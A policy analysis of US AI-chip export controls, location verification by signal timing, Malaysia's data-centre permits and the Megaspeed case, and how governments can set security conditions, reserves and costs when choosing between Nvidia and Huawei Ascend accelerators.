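A data centre that passes more thorough checks in advance can sometimes avoid applying for a licence for each shipment. In October 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) opened its validated end-user programme, an older scheme for trusted foreign companies, to data centres. Applicants had to disclose their customers, physical and network security, suppliers and links to arms-embargoed countries, and accept visits by American officials. The United States could also ask the host government for assurances. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) would have extended the programme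 and combined it with limits on how much computing power most countries could import. The American government never enforced the framework, and the November rule formally rescinds it.

The United States has made its largest arrangements of this kind with individual companies in the Gulf. When Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in the Emirati AI company G42 in 2024, the two companies signed an assurance agreement that the American and Emirati governments supported. G42 had already said it would phase out Chinese hardware. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the company could seek financial penalties through arbitration in London if G42 broke its promises.

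In May 2025 the American and Emirati governments announced plans for a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. The White House said the Emirates would align their national security regulations with those of the United States, including protections against diversion, and the Commerce Department said American companies would operate the data centres. In November 2025 Commerce approved exports to G42 and to Humain, a Saudi state-backed company. Each could receive the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, more than 150 times the new rule's computing-power threshold. Commerce said the approvals depended on "rigorous security and reporting requirements", which it did not publish in full.

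Most of the terms are private, so another country can't simply ask for the same ones, and outsiders can't judge whether the Emirates accepted more than Malaysia would have to. Having to remove Chinese equipment would be a particular problem for Malaysia, because no company could run both of its planned systems if Washington asked the operator of the American one to make the same promise as G42. Gulf governments also brought money that few other hosts can offer, including a promise to invest in American data centres, so their terms are weaker evidence of what Washington would offer a poorer country.

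### Finding a chip by timing its answer

Customer checks and occasional inspections could miss a chip removed from a data centre between visits, so some American lawmakers want chips to include a way to verify their location. The most practical method is to send the chip a message and time the response. Because no signal can travel faster than light, the response time limits how far away the chip can be.

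A trusted server in a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number that it has never used before. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back. The landmark checks the signature and the time the reply took. The chip can be no farther away than

distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Suppose a landmark in Singapore receives a reply from a chip after 4 milliseconds. Signals travel through ordinary optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres per second, so the chip is within 200,000 × 0.004 ÷ 2, or 400 kilometres. A smuggler might use radio links or newer kinds of fibre, which carry signals at nearly the speed of light, so allowing for these raises the limit to 600 kilometres. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, and a reply from there would take at least 17 milliseconds.

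Delays can make a chip look farther away than it is, but never nearer. If a busy network stretched the reply to 30 milliseconds, the chip could be up to 3,000 kilometres away at ordinary fibre speed, a range that includes Shenzhen. That result would be inconclusive and should not be treated as evidence of smuggling. Even the 4-millisecond reply doesn't establish which country the chip is in, since parts of Malaysia and Indonesia lie within 400 kilometres of Singapore. Landmarks in several cities would narrow the area.

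The method also assumes that nobody has extracted the secret key from the chip. With that key, a cheap computer in Johor could answer on behalf of an accelerator in Shenzhen. And timing doesn't show who is using the chip. An H100 in Johor would pass the test even while a company in Beijing was renting it, so location checks would help with smuggling but not with the remote access that the November rule is meant to stop.

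The main proposal to make such checks compulsory is the Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, with a companion bill in the House. As introduced, it would require location verification on advanced chips within six months of becoming law, and exporters would have to tell BIS if they learned that a chip had been moved or tampered with. The bill does not appear to have become law. But BIS can attach conditions to individual licences, so a country that now needs licences could face the requirement before Congress acts.

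Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had developed software that could estimate which country a chip was in, partly from the delay in its communication with Nvidia's servers. The software would work first on Blackwell chips. Nvidia described it as an optional, read-only monitoring service that customers would install themselves, and the company's Fleet Intelligence service appears to be the result. An honest operator could use it to show that its chips were where they should be, but a smuggler would not install it.

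### When American conditions meet the host's own law

Licence applications and customer checks give the US government information about a data centre's customers. Most of it concerns companies, which privacy law doesn't protect, but the names and passport details of directors and owners are personal data. A Malaysian operator could usually send these details if it met the conditions in the country's privacy act. In the EU, a foreign authority's demand doesn't by itself justify the transfer unless an international agreement supports it. Without one, the operator would need another legal basis.

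Usage records can be more sensitive than customers' names. If a defence ministry rents part of a data centre, a log of how many chips it uses each night might reveal when it is planning an operation, and giving that log to a foreign government could break the host's secrecy laws. The host could instead ask its own regulator to check the records and certify that no restricted customer has passed the threshold. The United States would then have to rely on that regulator, and it may be reluctant to do so in a country it has called a diversion risk.

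China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law might also apply to an operator that cites the American rule when dropping a Chinese tenant, just as it might to a bank that refused to finance Ascend chips.

Inspections raise a question of sovereignty, because officials of one state can't use their powers in another without its consent. BIS stations export control officers abroad, who visit buyers with the host government's permission. If the host government prevents a check on a company for 60 days, a 2022 policy allows BIS to put the company on its Unverified List, which makes exports to it harder. After another 60 days, BIS can begin moving the company to the Entity List.

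A joint visit is usually the easiest solution. American officials need to count chips, read serial numbers and look at customer records, which they can do without logging in to the machines or accessing the files on them. Host officials can accompany them and keep a copy of whatever they take away. If the host makes Huawei's engineers work under escort, it should escort American inspectors too.

A chip that reports to its vendor is harder to reconcile with host rules, especially in a government system that the operator has isolated. The operator would have to open its gateway to a foreign server, and inspecting the messages would lengthen the measured response time. Each extra millisecond adds 100 kilometres to the distance limit at ordinary fibre speed, so a gateway that took 5 milliseconds to check a challenge and its reply would raise the limit from 400 to 900 kilometres. That would still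 rule out Shenzhen, so message inspection and location checks can be compatible if the landmark is close enough.

### Is a location check remote access?

American proposals for location tracking were one reason China's internet regulator questioned Nvidia about the H20. Other host countries could reasonably ask whether a check that the United States wants for export control amounts to the outside access their own conditions forbid.

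A location check needs only a short question from a landmark server and a signed answer from the accelerator. It doesn't let the server log in, read files or change settings, and the host's gateway can block any message that doesn't have the expected length and format. The server needn't belong to Nvidia or the US government. The host could run it, or ask a neutral country to, and share only the result, so the check would reveal much less than a crash report.

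One argument against these checks is that a sealed data centre would have to answer outside messages for as long as its chips ran, and the software handling those messages would need regular updates from the vendor. The signed answers could also carry hidden data, because some signature methods include a random-looking number that a chip built to leak data could set. If each answer hid 32 bytes, a chip checked once a day would leak about 12 kilobytes a year, roughly the size of one citizen's file. A cluster of 2,000 such chips would leak about six files a day. The locations may also be secret, since a list of where a government keeps its accelerators would help an enemy choose targets.

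How much this matters depends mostly on what happens when a chip fails to respond. If the operator only gets a call or a visit, the check is a disclosure that the host can limit and sometimes refuse. If the chip slows down or stops, whoever runs the landmark can switch it off by withholding the next query, and the host has accepted the kill switch it was trying to keep out. The bill as introduced would require verification and reports, not automatic shutdown, but a later update could add shutdown to chips that have an online check.

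A host country can check whether it treats vendors consistently by asking if it would accept a Huawei Ascend chip that had to report its location to Shenzhen every day. If officials would reject that as a security risk, they should ask Nvidia for the safeguards they would want from Huawei, such as a landmark server outside the vendor's control and a written promise that the chips will keep working without it.

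### Malaysia's permits

In July 2025, before the November rule, Malaysia began requiring a permit to export high-performance AI chips of US origin or send them through the country, with at least 30 days' notice. The restriction followed pressure from Washington, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026). The permit rule applies only to American chips, though the law behind it, the Strategic Trade Act 2010, also covers goods from elsewhere, so exporting Ascend chips wouldn't require the same permit. A rule that covered powerful chips of any origin would look less like enforcement on Washington's behalf.

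The case of Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, exposed a larger gap in the permit rule. According to Tan (2026), in *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms*, the *New York Times* reported that Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, ran Nvidia chips for the Chinese company Alibaba at a data centre in Johor. If so, the chips could serve a Chinese customer without leaving Malaysia, so nobody would have needed an export permit.

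American officials had been investigating Megaspeed since 2024, on suspicion that it had routed restricted chips to buyers in China. They asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. The next month Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no-sell" list, and American and Singaporean officials jointly inspected a site and interviewed Megaspeed's chief executive, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026). Megaspeed denies the allegations and says it takes its duties under American law extremely seriously.

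On 12 November 2026 Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said he had no plans to investigate Speedmatrix. He couldn't see which law would apply if the company was buying GPUs for its own use in data centres. That was a fair description of the permit rule. By 18 November, two days after Washington released its own rule, Malaysia was investigating the company, according to a Reuters story on AsiaOne. Johari still said that Malaysia had received no evidence of tenants re-exporting chips, and that any accuser would have to produce shipping records.

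A few days later the United States put seven companies on the Entity List, including Megaspeed, Speedmatrix and a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) notes that the order cites a "significant risk" of diversion but doesn't say that any has happened. BIS will by default refuse licences to send the companies anything under its control. Malaysia's investment agency then told data centres not to host the seven companies, rent them space or provide them with services. The trade ministry also pointed out that PT Megaspeed International, one of the three companies listed under Malaysia, wasn't Malaysian. It is an Indonesian subsidiary, and the investment agency had no record of it as an operator or tenant in Malaysia.

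Malaysian operators therefore had to cut off customers because of a foreign finding of risk, before their own government had finished investigating. This hurts the companies if the suspicion is wrong, but defying the list would have done more harm to everyone else, because Washington had just threatened countries that tolerate evasion.

### A law to watch the data centres

Malaysia is considering a law that would require companies planning data centres to tell the government who will operate them, where they will be and how many GPUs they will bring in. Johari said the aim is to make sure restricted chips are for use in Malaysia and not for re-export.

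Tom's Hardware reports in *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption* that officials would also use electricity consumption to look for missing chips, but it doubts that this will work without physical audits. A thousand H100s can draw up to 700 kilowatts, excluding cooling and the rest of the servers. If meter readings suggest that they are drawing only 350, somebody may have removed half the chips, or all of them may be running at half load. The readings would be most useful for choosing which sites to inspect. They couldn't be used to identify a foreign tenant, because a chip uses the same power whoever rents it.

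To close the gap that Speedmatrix exposed, the law would have to cover who uses the chips as well as how many there are. A register of large tenants and their owners, checked by Malaysian officials, would help operators comply with the American threshold. It would also give Malaysia its own information when Washington accused a local company. The government could include tenants who use Ascend chips in the same register, since it has an interest in knowing who rents computing power on its territory, whichever country made the chips.

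Johari has told operators to comply with the American rule for now while he asks Washington to clarify it, particularly its terms on licences and services to third parties. His ministry will pass the requirements on to all 117 approved projects, of which 55 are operating. Data centres and cloud computing accounted for 123.5 billion ringgit (about $30 billion) of approved investment in the first nine months of 2026, or 35.2% of Malaysia's total, according to *'Sudden chill amid a boom'* (Mustaffa, 2026).

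Some of those projects depended on Chinese customers. Samuel Tan, who runs a property consultancy, told Mustaffa that investors had become more selective but hadn't left, and that projects with no clear way to comply could struggle to raise money. A former manager of a Malaysian project, speaking anonymously from Shanghai, guessed that up to half of the contracted future capacity in Southeast Asia "may not happen". He said some operators had reserved large amounts of electricity and expected to sell half of that capacity to Chinese clients. The proposed law would make operators pay for electricity capacity they don't use.

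## Which conditions suit which workloads?

Malaysia can set conditions for each of its two national AI systems based on the work that system does. A hospital and a tourist office could buy identical accelerators but need quite different conditions, because they could lose very different things.

### Four policies and who supports them

A government can refuse a distrusted vendor, admit it for limited uses, admit it while keeping a second vendor in reserve, or admit it on the same terms as other vendors.

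Refusal makes most sense where a loss would be permanent and inspectors can't rule it out. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) makes this case for American defence work, arguing that sensitive systems can't run on infrastructure from companies whose staff, security practices and finances nobody has vetted to the standard that classified work requires. China follows similar reasoning when it bars its government agencies from using Nvidia's H200. But the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power behind the most advanced AI, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), so a third country that refused both countries' vendors would have few alternatives.

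The argument for allowing distrusted accelerators only for limited uses is that most government computing isn't secret. Germany took this approach to 5G when it let operators keep Huawei antennas but not Huawei network cores, and China did the same with the H200 by allowing companies to buy the chip for commercial work. The weakness is that uses tend to expand. If a cluster for translating leaflets has spare capacity, a hospital will eventually ask to use it, and someone needs the authority to refuse.

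Malaysia ended up with two vendors under American pressure, but there is a reasonable argument for the policy. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) describes hedging between great powers as insurance against committing too early to one of them. It cites South Korea, which won conditional American permission to send chipmaking equipment to its companies' plants in China without a licence for each shipment. Washington replaced that permission with yearly approvals in 2025, so the gains from hedging can be temporary. *Sovereign by necessity?* also warns that countries may have to limit their cooperation with China to keep their access to advanced AI.

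Host governments base the argument on independence. Malaysia is determined not to take sides, according to The Star's *Pax Silica* (2026), and InternetUA reports that Prime Minister Anwar doesn't want the country to be merely a consumer of foreign technology. Buying from two foreign vendors doesn't achieve that by itself. His government is encouraging local telecom companies to build wider AI systems with foreign partners, which might do more if the companies learn to run the machines and move software between them.

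Few governments openly defend unrestricted admission, though some officials in Kuala Lumpur come close by calling their choice of chips purely commercial. The argument for it is good when a service is low-stakes, because conditions cost money and delay useful work, and nobody has documented a vendor using an accelerator against a customer.

The United States has come closest to campaigning officially for this, on behalf of its own vendors. David Sacks, then advising President Trump on AI, argued in 2025 for spreading American AI hardware around the world, with security guardrails, before Huawei could catch up, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Malaysia downplays Huawei deal as US aims to curb China AI power*. The guardrails in Washington's arrangements since then mainly keep chips and computing power away from China. They do little to protect a host country from a bad update, so a country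 that accepts Sacks's argument still has to write its own conditions.

In July 2026 Secretary of State Marco Rubio told American diplomats to push back against talk of a "kill switch" in American technology, according to The Star's *Rubio tells diplomats to play down talk of American tech 'kill switch'* (2026). That talk followed a short-lived White House decision to keep foreigners from the most advanced American AI models. Rubio's assurance deserves as little weight as Huawei's promise to refuse requests from Beijing, because neither can bind a future government. But an American company needs no hidden function in a chip to cut off access to a model that runs on its own computers. The White House decision would not have stopped a ministry from running a downloaded model on its own accelerators.

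### Three workloads

| | Chatbot over public documents | Hospital records | Defence planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst plausible loss | Wrong advice to thousands of people, exposure of what they asked | Patients' records copied abroad, a harmful error in treatment | An enemy reads the plans, or the system stops in a war |
| Conditions that reduce it | Separate network, removal of names, regular checks of answers | Isolation, outbound limits, local administrators, staged updates, codes instead of names, a doctor's decision on every case | The same isolation and update rules, no link to any outside network, a second vendor's system, staff who can plan without either |
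| Harm left over | Occasional wrong answers, outages | A slow leak of single files, errors that doctors miss | A shutdown set before delivery, subtly bad advice |
| Would anyone notice? | Outages at once, errors if staff check samples | Outages at once, a leak perhaps never | A shutdown at once but too late, bad advice perhaps never |
| Policy that fits best | Unrestricted, or limited to this use | Limited use, with a reserve | Refusal of any vendor whose home state may be the opponent, and a reserve for the others |

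The chatbot's documents are public, but users reveal private information when they ask about subjects such as bankruptcy or an HIV clinic. The operator can remove names and account numbers from questions before they reach the accelerator, without the vendor's help. It should also keep the chatbot off the networks that hold other government files, so that a break-in can't spread to them.

A cap on outgoing traffic prevents bulk theft of the hospital's records but not the theft of one politician's file. Replacing names with codes, and keeping the list of codes on a separate server, makes a stolen file less useful, but doctors' notes often contain enough detail to identify a patient anyway.

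Isolating a defence ministry's system removes most of the risk of theft, but the risk of sabotage remains. Officials should ask whether the vendor's home state would gain if the system failed in the crisis it was built for. China and Malaysia both claim waters off Malaysia's coast, so it would be reckless for Malaysia to plan the defence of those waters on Ascend chips. Egypt's air force already relies on American F-16s, many of which Washington could ground by withholding parts, so an Nvidia cluster would add less to Egypt's dependence on the United States than to that of a country with no American weapons. A government that expects American sanctions should treat Nvidia chips as riskier than Ascends.

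Export law treats the vendors differently even for a harmless chatbot. A ministry can license an Nvidia chip, while the American presumption against Huawei's Ascend chips applies whatever the use. This difference also depends on current US policy. 凤凰网 reports that American chip export limits won't affect Malaysia's US-backed system, but Washington can change those limits.

### What a country can run without help

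A middle-income country can isolate a cluster, limit what leaves it, employ its own administrators and install updates in stages. It needs competent network engineers to do this, but it doesn't need chip designers or access to the vendor's designs.

Staffing is probably the main cost. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one administrator on duty at all times takes about five people once holidays and sickness are included. If two people have to approve every sensitive change, it takes about ten. The government can train the administrators with the vendor's courses, but their employer should be local.

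For a staged update, the operator installs the new version on one server and sends it, say, 1,000 realistic requests with known answers. The operator then compares the results with the old version's, watches for new connections, and updates the other servers only if nothing looks wrong. A successful start-up isn't enough. *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (Yu, 2026) found that an Ascend system could start normally and then fail on its first real request.

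Yu moved two demanding applications to a machine with 16 Ascend 910 chips. One used an AI model to grade other models' answers, and the other answered questions about images. Both worked only after twelve changes to the source code of the Ascend plug-in for vLLM, a popular free program for running models. Under sustained load the chips sometimes faulted and stopped the program, so a separate program checked on it every 30 seconds and restarted it when necessary. Yu could rarely work out the cause of a fault from the error messages.

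Such faults make conditions harder to comply with. An operator who can't interpret a crash will be tempted to send the vendor a crash report or let the vendor's engineers log in. For now this is a bigger problem with Ascends than with Nvidia's chips, because Ascend software is younger. Yu chose unusually hard applications, though, and expects later versions to fix several of the defects.

When Yu split the model across groups of chips, a bug silently corrupted its output. To catch such errors, Yu advises comparing the results, layer by layer, with those of a trusted version on other hardware. A planted error could easily pass for a bug of this kind, so checking answers on a second vendor's machines helps against both sabotage and ordinary faults.

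Other conditions require rare skills or the vendor's cooperation. Reviewing a chip's design or inspecting firmware source code requires both, and only the vendor can give the buyer a signing key. On current terms, insisting on these conditions for every workload would mean refusing both vendors, so a country should reserve them for systems like defence planning.

### Sharing an inspection centre

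Neighbouring countries could share the cost of inspection. Britain's centre for inspecting Huawei equipment had 39 staff. At an assumed $100,000 per person, a similar centre would cost $3.9 million a year, or about a tenth of the value of Egypt's proposed Ascend order. Five countries sharing it would each pay $780,000 a year, and their combined orders might persuade a vendor to disclose more about its products.

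Governments already share some product testing. About thirty countries, including Malaysia, Singapore and the United States but not China, accept one another's security certificates under the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement. Since 2014, they have generally done so only for the lower levels of scrutiny. A smaller group of European countries has accepted much deeper evaluations of smart cards from one another. Governments seem willing to rely on another country's basic checks, but want a much closer relationship before they rely on its deeper evaluations.

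Southeast Asian countries would find it difficult to run a shared centre. The Philippines is an American ally and Cambodia is close to China, so a finding against either vendor would embarrass at least one government. Each country would also have to accept the others' security vetting, and the findings would help only if all the countries ran the same versions. A shared centre would face the same export-law obstacles as a national one, whichever vendor's chips it examined, and its findings on Ascends could still reach Beijing under China's two-day reporting rule.

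The countries could start by sharing with one another the hash of every firmware file they receive and the outside connections their machines attempt, a smaller step that needs nobody's permission. If Malaysia and Thailand received different files for the same product and version, both would know to ask why. This could expose a version made for one country, but not a backdoor that every customer received.

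### Moving the software

A trained model is a file of numbers and can move to any vendor's chips. Programs written in PyTorch, a free framework that most AI developers use, also move fairly easily. *Intern Lumina U2* (2026) describes an image and language model that its developers trained and run entirely on Huawei's Ascend chips. One imported module redirects the program's CUDA calls to Huawei's software. The developers still had to adapt to the different set of operators in CANN, Huawei's software for Ascend chips, as well as functions that behaved differently and tight memory limits.

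Code written directly for the chip is much harder to move. According to *AgenticCANN* (2026), CUDA programmers divide work among many small threads. On an Ascend, they have to cut the data into blocks that fit a small memory on the chip, queue the transfers, and mark where one stage must wait for another. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) notes that Huawei provides migration tools, but *MindVL* (2025) warns that simple adaptation leads to high costs and worse performance. MindVL's developers built a separate training framework instead.

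The work also recurs, because new model families bring new kinds of calculation and engineers have to tune each one for Ascends, according to *CANN Bench* (2026), whose contact author works at Huawei. A ministry that runs a popular free model can usually wait for the vendor or the model's developers to do this, but one with its own unusual model can't.

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *TrainBridge*, provide some of the few measured results. They moved training programs from Nvidia's H100 to Huawei's Ascend 910C, then let AI coding agents speed them up. One program trains a small language model on eight chips:

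| Version | Training time |
|---|---|
| H100, optimised | 128 seconds |
| Ascend 910C, first working version | 563 seconds |
| After 12 hours with an ordinary coding agent | 419 seconds |
| After 12 hours with the researchers' method | 283 seconds |

Four other programs at first took an average of 2.8 times as long on the Ascends as on the H100s. After the agents tuned each program for up to eight hours, the programs took 1.5 times as long. The Ascend 910C has about 76% of the H100's peak speed for this kind of arithmetic, so the hardware alone would explain a factor of about 1.3. Most of the initial gap was therefore due to software, and the tuning closed most of it.

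That is encouraging, but the programs were small and ran on at most eight chips. The hours exclude the first port, and a ministry would also have to move its logins, document search and monitoring. The method also used the optimised Nvidia version as a guide. The researchers didn't test a move from Huawei to Nvidia, which should be easier in one way, because Nvidia's software is more mature.

Licences could obstruct a move between Huawei's and Nvidia's chips in either direction. Under Huawei's licence, a ministry that adapted CANN code couldn't reuse it on Nvidia's chips without permission. Nvidia's CUDA licence has forbidden customers from reverse-engineering compiled programs to run them on other companies' chips. A ministry can avoid both problems by keeping its own code in PyTorch and buying as little vendor-specific software as possible.

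### What a reserve adds to the bill

Suppose a ministry uses 200 Nvidia B300s to answer staff questions and wants a Huawei reserve for emergencies. The B300s cost $8 million at the price Epoch AI uses. Two Ascend 950DTs together match one B300 in memory bandwidth, which matters most for this workload, and cost about as much at Epoch AI's prices. The table adds the cost of four engineers to keep the software working on both kinds of chip, assuming $75,000 a year each for five years. It leaves out servers, networking and electricity.

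| Reserve | Ascends needed | Cost of chips | With engineers | Added to the bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the work, at full speed | 100 | $2 million | $3.5 million | 44% |
| A quarter of the work, if poor software halves the speed | 200 | $4 million | $5.5 million | 69% |
| All the work, at full speed | 400 | $8 million | $9.5 million | 119% |

The ministry might pay less for the chips, though a ministry abroad buying a hundred is unlikely to get DeepSeek's price. *DeepSeek's Huawei Order* (AsiaAI.FYI, 2026) says DeepSeek was reportedly ordering 160,000 of them for $2.56 billion, or $16,000 each. The sums are similar in the reverse case, where 50 B300s could cover a quarter of the work of 400 Ascends for the same $2 million.

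Yu concludes that engineering costs more than hardware on a platform like Ascend, but gives no hours or amounts. That is plausible for a machine with 16 chips. At Epoch AI's price for the 950DT, it would cost about $320,000, roughly a year's pay for the four engineers. The conclusion is less plausible for a large cluster, because the software work doesn't grow in proportion to the number of chips. For a system ten times the size of the ministry's, the same four engineers and a reserve of one quarter would add about 27%.

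A reserve is worth the money only if it wouldn't fail for the same reason as the main system. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) points out that a second chip designer adds little security if both designers depend on the same factory or memory supplier. TSMC makes Nvidia's chips and made the dies in the Huawei 910Cs that TechInsights took apart, so a crisis in Taiwan could leave a buyer of both without replacements. AMD would be a good reserve against a faulty Nvidia update but not against a US government order. Even Nvidia and Huawei aren't fully independent supplies, since the United States could punish a country for its Ascends by withholding Nvidia chips.

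### Running without the vendor

Most of the protection against a cut-off has to be in place before it happens. The contract should secure on-site spares and offline licences, give the buyer a last chance to order parts before the vendor discontinues them, and require the vendor to hand over data and logs in documented formats. The ministry should also run its essential services on the reserve for a week each year. Otherwise it may discover in an emergency that nobody has updated the reserve's software.

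Accelerators wear out. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, faulty GPUs or their memory interrupted the work 220 times in 54 days. If every interruption had required replacing a chip, Meta would have lost about 9% of those chips a year. The true rate was probably lower, since many faults clear after a restart. No comparable figure for Ascends appears to be public.

| Share of chips that fail each year | Still working after five years, of 200 | Spares needed to keep 200 running | Cost of spare B300s |
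|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | about 172 | 30 | $1.2 million |
| 9% | about 125 | 90 | $3.6 million |

Even with no spares, the ministry could lose its vendor and still have more than half its computing power five years later. The software would become outdated sooner. The cluster could keep running its existing model, but new models might need operators that nobody had written for it. With the vendor's support, this can take years to become a problem. Nvidia didn't drop its 2017 data-centre chip, the V100, from new versions of CUDA until 2025. After a cut-off, it could become a problem as soon as the next important model appeared.

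The workloads differ in how long they could run safely with unpatched security flaws. The public chatbot would have to move first, because anyone can send it requests and the operator could no longer patch the vendor's firmware. It is also the easiest to move, since public documents can go to almost any cloud. The hospital could keep an isolated cluster for longer while it prepared the reserve. The defence ministry could run a sealed system for years without updates, but it could not move the workload elsewhere at short notice, so it has the best claim on the spare chips.
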